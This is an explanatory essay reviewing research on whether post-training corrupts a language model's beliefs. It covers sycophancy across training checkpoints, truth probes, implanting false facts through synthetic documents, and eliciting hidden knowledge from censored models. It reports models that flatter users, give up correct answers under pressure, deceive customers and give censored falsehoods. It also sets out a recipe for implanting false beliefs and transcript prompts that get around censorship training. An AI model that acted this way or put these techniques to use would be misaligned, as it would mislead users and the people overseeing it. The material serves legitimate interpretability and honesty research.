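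Probabilities can also change between checkpoints for reasons unrelated to belief. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that post-training widened the lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up by a factor of about two to twenty, while accuracy on most of their tests moved by only a few points. A rise in a measured belief from 0.7 to 0.99 may only reflect this general sharpening. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

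The more important limit is that the facts were in the prompt, so the model could answer the belief question correctly just by reading the product list. The equivalent Sydney conversation would have "Capital: Canberra" in the system prompt. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained to please customers can still read an unwelcome fact while denying it, but it gives little evidence about facts the model has to recall from its weights, such as the capital of Australia.

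The shopping setup was also unusually poor for teaching honesty, because it rewarded only the satisfaction of raters who were played by a language model and couldn't check anything. A company whose raters look up facts would give its model a different incentive. The "before" models already replied like assistants, so the comparison isolates the effect of the shopping training, not of post-training as a whole.

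### Why a fall in accuracy doesn't settle it

The shopping models also did worse on questions that came without a product list. After RLHF on shopping conversations alone, their accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. A habit of saying pleasant things could have spread beyond shopping conversations, or the training could equally have damaged the models' knowledge.

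An earlier experiment had the same ambiguity. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each model before this training, after SFT, and after preference training. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly at the SFT stage. The models also became much more likely to agree with stereotypes in the user's prompt. The researchers suspected that sycophancy explained the agreement with stereotypes, but the TruthfulQA questions included no user opinion to agree with.

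Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 such questions correctly before training and 45 after. It may have lost 15 facts, it may still represent them but have learned that people like to hear the popular answer, or it may have become worse at multiple-choice questions. Accuracy would be the same in all three cases, so the investigator would have to test each of the 15 facts by other means, such as tasks that depend on it or a probe that works on both checkpoints.

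Accuracy can also stay the same while honesty falls. The trained shopping chatbot could have answered every question about capitals as well as before and still sold people the wrong television.

### Whether the truth direction survives

A probe can compare two checkpoints only if both represent truth in roughly the same way. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, comparing each base model with a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version and with the finished assistant. They showed each model four examples labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a simple statement, such as that Seattle is in France. They then found a truth direction in each model by taking the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements.

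The directions were very similar across the stages and could be used interchangeably. When a probe built on the Llama base model classified the finished assistant's activations, its accuracy on six datasets ranged from 2.3 points below that of the assistant's own probe to 3.8 points above it. Du and colleagues also tested steering, measuring how far adding a direction pushed the model from "FALSE" to "TRUE" or back, as a share of the largest possible change. The assistant's own direction moved it by 0.62 to 0.88 of that maximum, and the base model's direction moved it by 0.66 to 0.90.

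The refusal results make this more convincing, because they show that the method can detect a direction that post-training has changed. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, whereas removing the base model's refusal direction left them at 95%.

Du and colleagues also patched activations between checkpoints. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the later model, but those from the later model often failed in the base model. This supports patching from an earlier checkpoint into a later one when looking for the cause of a false answer. Patching in the other direction is less informative, because a failure may only mean that the base model can't use the newer representation.

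However, a model's beliefs can change even if its truth direction stays the same, because training could move a single statement along that direction. If developers trained a model directly on documents stating that Sydney is the capital, they might shift only the reading for that statement. The investigator therefore has to compare the reading for the disputed statement itself at both checkpoints.

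In these tests, no user pressured the models. When Ying and colleagues looked at sycophantic lies, probes for ordinary truths did worse in chat models than in base models. The two results are compatible because post-training can preserve the distinction between true and false statements about cities and still change the activations when the model gives in to a user. In the Sydney conversation, a probe from the base model is therefore a reasonable way to judge "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as a plain statement, but a poor way to tell whether the assistant lied when it agreed.

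The kind of training may also matter. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to be more or less sycophantic and tracked the small set of activation patterns that go with sycophancy. On a scale where 1 means no change from the base model, the patterns scored 0.77 and 0.80 after SFT and 0.94 after DPO. The researchers conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the internal structure, while preference training mostly changes how the model uses it. But DPO also changed the behaviour much less. The copy meant to be more sycophantic scored 0.370 and the one meant to be less sycophantic scored 0.342, compared with 0.886 and 0.442 for SFT. We would expect training that barely changes what a model does to leave its internals alone. Pandey's evidence that Meta's retraining of Llama 70B left the shared heads in place is stronger on this point, because that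 retraining did change the model's behaviour.

### Choosing the "before"

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, since people tend to rate agreement highly. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this on three models whose developers had published a checkpoint from every stage of training. One of their tests measures how often a model gives up a correct answer in mathematics or medicine after a user pushes back.

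| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

All three gave way most often as base models. On two other tests, which measured agreement with users' opinions and flattering personal advice, most of the increase happened by the end of SFT. The exception was OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose from 71.6% to 79.6% during SFT and reached 93.5% in the final model.

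Yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage. A rate of 60.5% cannot double, so the two tests must measure different behaviour. Half of the preference pairs in that stage simply matched a reply from a large model with one from a much smaller model, and training on those pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs that GPT had judged. A developer can apparently make a model more agreeable even when no rater has favoured agreeable replies.

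Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by separating how far a claim moves a model from how strongly the model preferred its original answer. Suppose a base model prefers Canberra to Sydney by 1.5 in log-odds, and a user's opinion moves it 2 toward Sydney, so it switches its answer. After post-training, it prefers Canberra by 6 and the same opinion moves it by 4, so it stays with Canberra. If we count only changed answers, post-training appears to have fixed the problem, even though the user's opinion now moves the model twice as far.

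They also found that the position of the claim matters. Across 13 checkpoints of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even the base models deferred to a claim placed next to the question, and they gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. But when the user waited for an answer and then objected "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base. When the user's reply named a different answer, as in the Sydney conversation, post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence was placed beside the original question, they switched on 12% to 52%.

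In conversation, several models switched answers about equally often however firmly they had held their first answer. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because someone weighing evidence should give up a weakly held answer more readily than a firm one. But for the models that switched nearly every time, a very large shift toward the user's answer would produce the same pattern. The measurements also come from the models' output probabilities, so they can't show whether a model still represented its first answer as true.

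A base model may also be an imperfect baseline because it may already give way to users. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, mostly on moral questions. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves and had a user disagree with it. In OLMo 3 7B, the user's opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first phase of pretraining, and by 59 points 2,000 training steps later, after the developers had begun mixing in data that contained instructions. OLMo 3 had therefore learned a good deal about answering users by the time it officially became a base model. In most of the lines, models gave way to some extent before post-training began. This seems to conflict with the finding that base models keep their answers, but a model may abandon a verdict that someone else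 wrote for it more easily than one it produced itself.

Huang and Cai also looked at which questions each model gave way on under pressure, and found that this pattern formed mostly during post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, they first predicted the pattern from how an earlier or related model behaved without pressure. Adding how the model's own preference-training checkpoint behaved under pressure removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding the same information from a different assistant built on the same base model removed only 19%. If an investigator can't get the Sydney assistant's own earlier checkpoints, such a relative may therefore be a poor substitute, because it could give way just as often overall and still answer Canberra under pressure.

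## Testing models trained on falsehoods

Rewarding a chatbot for satisfying shoppers mainly changed what it claimed rather than what it believed. Training is more likely to corrupt a belief when the training text states the falsehood, such as documents saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia. But if an assistant trained on those documents names Sydney, that doesn't prove it believes the claim, because it could have only learned to recite it or to play the part of someone who believes it.

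### How researchers implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues implant a false claim in a finished assistant in three steps.

1. They write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with the reasons for it and its consequences. For Sydney, these might explain that parliament moved there from Canberra in 1988.
2. A language model turns the description into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers, each around 500 tokens long. It then revises them to make them more consistent with the description. A travel guide might take the claim for granted by telling visitors how to walk from the Opera House to parliament.
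3. The researchers mix these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the assistant to predict the text, as in pretraining.

For the main experiments they implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously false | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |
| False on a technical point | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
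| False event from before the training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022. |
| False event from after the training data ended | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024. |

The claim that Sydney is Australia's capital would belong with the obviously false ones, such as the claim that New Zealand has a third main island with a capital called Meridian.

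When the researchers trained a model only on paraphrases of the original description, it gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as a model trained on more varied documents, but it used the claim much less in tasks that depended on it indirectly. So a model can learn to give an implanted answer without learning much of what follows from it.

The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief only in the obviously false claims, although the model easily recognised the notice when they asked it whether the documents were trustworthy.

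### Using and defending the claim

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with two other methods. The first was a system prompt asserting the false claim, the best of 20 written by Claude. The second, AlphaEdit, directly alters the weights that link two things, such as cakes and their baking temperature. A language model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the truth.

The researchers first tested whether a model used a false claim when nobody had asked about it. A model with the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Prompted models and document-trained models both applied the false claims widely, while edited models mostly failed to. The document-trained models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although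 their training documents were all in English.

They then used a system prompt to warn the model that recent training had taught it something false, and to tell it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the model to find the errors in a text that stated the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was obviously false. In one debate about the Kansas vote, the prompted model ended by calling its own account "problematic", while the document-trained model kept defending the invented result.

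Longer reasoning had no consistent effect on six implanted claims either. Qwen3 32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens while questioning its own knowledge, but it switched between the false claim and the truth in at most 10% of its chains of reasoning.

A simulated web search was more effective. When the results contradicted an implanted claim, the trained models became much less likely to repeat it. But results supporting the false claim swayed the original model about as strongly, even though it had learned the truth in the ordinary way. So the fact that a model gives way to apparent evidence doesn't show that its implanted belief was shallow.

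The tests sometimes gave conflicting results about whether a model believed a falsehood. One model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Which implanted facts a probe can still pick out

The researchers also read the models' activations with an ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 statements that put real people, companies and plants into the right or wrong category. The probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false for most claims, except the most obviously false ones.

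However, the probe gave much the same reading for the prompted models, which abandoned their claims when challenged. A flipped reading therefore doesn't prove that training has changed a belief, because a convincing system prompt can flip it too. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the reading moved back toward the truth much further in the prompted models than in the document-trained ones.

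In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues used documents to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other subjects that they had left alone. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe could succeed only if a single direction marked implanted falsehoods as false and genuine facts as true. Including implanted true facts made it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting training on synthetic documents.

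The probe picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The misses on later events are weak evidence of corruption, because the original model had never learned what happened and the false version was often more plausible to it anyway. The three misses on earlier events are better evidence, because the documents had to override information that was probably in the model's training data.

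A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The researchers broke a similar probe's direction down into features. Some responded to conspiracy theories and false geography, as one would hope, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may have detected claims that the training text presented as surprising. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the probe used here read only one layer and could find only linear differences.

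### Believing a claim or acting it out

One researcher repeated an earlier version of these tests with the false claim that honey spoils quickly. The researcher trained a model on documents, and also told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that the claim was true. The pretending model scored 100% on all four measures of belief, and close to 100% when the prompt also warned it about false training, even though it was only following an instruction. Document training could work similarly if the model treats implausible text as a cue to pretend, and these measures would not reveal it.

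Slocum and colleagues also tested a model instructed to pretend, with a different result. It did well on ordinary questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its answers, while document-trained models still did well. They take this as a sign that document-trained models aren't just pretending. But the scrutiny prompt told the model to answer according to what it actually believed, which amounts to an order to stop pretending. A model that learned a role from documents has no instruction to pretend that this order would cancel, so it might keep playing the role.

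The researchers also trained a model to pretend. Every training conversation began with a system prompt stating that the claim was false and instructing the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer gave the false answer. So a model can learn to act out a claim without repeating it in ordinary conversation, whereas the document-trained models repeated their claims there too. This is evidence against the role-play explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the system prompt marked exactly when to pretend. A model that learned a role without such a cue might play it all the time.

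A better test may be to make the pretence dangerous to the user. Developers train assistants to avoid harming users, so a model that is only playing along should stop when a user is about to get hurt, while a model that believes the claim has no reason to stop. The researcher with the honey claim tried this by training Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents that recommended bleach as a sports drink. Users then said they planned to drink it undiluted. The document-trained model rarely encouraged them, and the pretending model did so most often, at 20%. If the training had worked, the test should have found the reverse. The training probably hadn't worked very well, since the trained model also scored low on open-ended questions about bleach. The documents may have contradicted themselves, because a language model with safety training had to write them.

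Slocum and colleagues had more success with a similar test. They put models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. On technical claims and on events from before the training data ended, the document-trained models gave the false answer much more often than a model told to pretend. This is their best evidence that the training did more than teach a role. But it assumes that a model drops a role to prevent harm, which isn't always true. DeepSeek's R1 has complied with a harmful request in a scenario that it described as fictional in its reasoning.

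One suggested improvement is to implant a fact that is dangerous only in combination with something else. For example, the documents might say that uranium is lighter than air, and a user might later ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. The documents alone would give the model no reason to refuse or hold back. In the Sydney case, a stranded traveller could ask where to fly today for an embassy that can replace a lost passport. An assistant that was only pretending to believe the implanted fact would have a reason to stop pretending and send the traveller to Canberra.

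### Why separable activations don't show a changed belief

A probe can usually distinguish a copy of a model trained on correct answers from a copy trained on wrong ones. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, tested this on five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari trained one copy of each model on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers, then used a new probe to try to separate the two copies' activations.

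The probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers of the four larger models, and 0.9997 in the smallest, Pythia-1.4B. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked on school and college exam questions, scoring at least 0.99 in the four larger models and 0.91 in Pythia. When Zolfaghari applied the same procedure to the models before fine-tuning, the best scores were only 0.72 to 0.84.

Zolfaghari warns against concluding that training on wrong answers reorganised how the models represent truth. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random sets of examples that had nothing to do with whether answers were right or wrong. A probe could also tell these copies apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Fine-tuning evidently leaves a strong trace in the activations whatever the data contain.

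Zolfaghari argues that this trace is largely separate from the difference between correct and incorrect training, because the two directions are almost at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.05. That argument is weaker than it looks, because each pair of training runs may leave a trace in its own direction. The trace that separates the two control copies may therefore differ from the one that separates the correct-answer copy from the wrong-answer copy, and the main probe could still mostly be detecting which copy produced the activations.

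To find out whether a belief has changed, an investigator has to compare a true and a false statement within each copy of the model. Suppose one copy of the assistant is trained on correct capitals and another on wrong ones, and a truth probe from the original model scores the correct and the wrong capital in each copy. The scores below are invented.

| Copy | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Canberra minus Sydney |
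|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct answers | +5 | −3 | 8 |
| Trained on wrong answers, with only a training trace | +9 | +1 | 8 |
| Trained on wrong answers, with a changed belief | −1 | +6 | −7 |

A new probe could easily distinguish either wrong-answer copy from the correct-answer copy. But in the copy with only a training trace, Canberra still scores above Sydney by the same margin as before, because the trace raised both scores by 4. Only a change in the difference between the two scores is evidence that the model now represents the capital differently.

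Zolfaghari also applied the probe's direction to reworded versions of the TruthfulQA questions. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing, and Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the wording of the questions. This conflicts with the exam results, since a direction tied to the wording of TruthfulQA shouldn't work almost perfectly on questions about physics and world history. The drop may instead have come from a difference in training settings between the models in this test and those in the main experiment, which Zolfaghari acknowledges is possible because the original computing environment had been lost. Either way, the direction is a poor candidate for a general representation of truth.

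Steering didn't settle whether the direction affects a model's answers, and Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about it. If the direction controlled whether a model answers correctly, pushing the activations one way should produce more wrong answers and pushing them the other way should produce fewer. In Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers rose from 53% of 60 questions to 80% with a push one way and to 78% with an equal push the other way. Many of the steered replies that Zolfaghari inspected just repeated a word or short string dozens of times, so their scores mean little.

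### What censored models still know

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which falsehoods a model has learned and what it knew before. They rarely know this about commercial models. Models from Chinese developers are a partial exception, because their training makes them refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried to recover what such models know about 12 of these subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

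The researchers wrote 90 test questions, collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model from OpenAI, and had another model check those facts. They sampled ten replies to each question and counted a fact as recovered if more replies stated it than contradicted it.

The two methods tested on all five censored models need no access to the weights. One presents the question in a plain transcript, without the usual chat format. In the transcript, a censored Chinese AI evades the question, followed by a note that a more objective AI would answer differently, and the model has to continue from the words "Unbiased AI". The other puts 16 questions on unrelated subjects before the sensitive one, along with truthful answers that the same model gave earlier. The table gives the percentage of facts recovered.

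| Model | Ordinary question | Transcript | 16 truthful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5 | 60.9 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 |

False statements also became rarer. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted 24.8% of the facts when the researchers asked it normally and 2.0% in the transcript. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the most effective method was further training on general examples of honesty, such as a model admitting that it had just deceived someone. This training raised recovery to 73.2%, while telling the model in the system prompt to act as a neutral encyclopedia raised it to only 26.9%.

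None of the examples or training data concerned the sensitive subjects, so the recovered facts must have come from the models' weights. A model might guess from hints in the transcript that a government had restricted a language in schools, but it is much less likely to guess the year the founder of Falun Gong left China. Censorship training had changed what the models reported about the recovered facts without erasing those facts.

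It is less clear which version the models treat as true. In the transcript, the model writes the lines of a character called "Unbiased AI", and a model can represent what a character would say without accepting it, as Llama did with Darwin's beliefs. The 16 examples are better evidence because they don't give the model a character to play. But Casademunt and colleagues found that even random chat examples made Qwen3-32B noticeably more honest, which suggests that filling the context with examples weakens the censorship, whatever they contain. We would expect a trained habit of answering, but not a settled belief, to depend on the form of the conversation in this way.

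The best evidence that the models recognise their own falsehoods comes from another test, in which the researchers gave each of the two smaller Qwen models its own reply, presented it as another model's work, and asked whether it was accurate. Qwen3-32B reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 83.2%, compared with 91.8% and 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same replies. If training had made these models believe the official account, they should have approved most of the false replies. The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked, though. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly whether its last reply had contained errors, it scored 34.4%, worse than guessing.

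These figures may overstate how much knowledge usually remains after censorship, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B often answered falsely but that they expected it to answer truthfully some of the time. It's also unclear why Qwen3-VL-8B still contradicted 20.2% of all the facts in the test after honesty training. It may have learned false versions of those facts, never learned the true ones, or still been censoring itself.

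### What would count as a corrupted representation

If an assistant says in every new conversation that Sydney is Australia's capital, the following tests help to show whether training has changed its representation of the capital or only taught it an answer or a role.

| Test | Representation changed | Only an answer or role learned |
|---|---|---|
| Give it tasks that depend on the capital without asking about it | It uses Sydney | It often uses Canberra |
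| Make the false answer harmful to the user | It still says Sydney | It is more likely to switch to Canberra |
| Add truthful examples on other subjects, or train it on general honesty | It still says Sydney | Canberra often comes back |
| Apply a truth probe from an earlier checkpoint | Sydney ranks above Canberra, and other capitals keep their readings | Canberra still ranks above Sydney |

The investigator also needs a control copy, trained on an equal number of synthetic documents about something true and unrelated. If the probe ranks Sydney above Canberra in that copy too, the documents about Sydney didn't cause the change.

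Each test can mislead when used alone, so the results have to agree. A model that plays a role all the time might treat Sydney as Australia's capital in every task, and a persuasive system prompt can reverse a probe's result without any training. Among the implanted claims, the three that come closest to agreement across the tests describe events from before the training data ended, and the stricter probe did not detect them. Models generally used and defended claims of this kind, even when the false answer would do harm. An obviously false claim, such as the one about Sydney, would be harder to implant so deeply.

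A representation can count as corrupted even if the true answer is still present. After its training on cakes, Qwen3 32B mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was the common advice, but still settled on 450°F. An assistant that had come to believe Sydney is Australia's capital might likewise remember that many people say Canberra. If a transcript then led it to write "Canberra" as an unbiased AI's answer, the investigator would still have to check which city it used when booking a client's flight to the capital.
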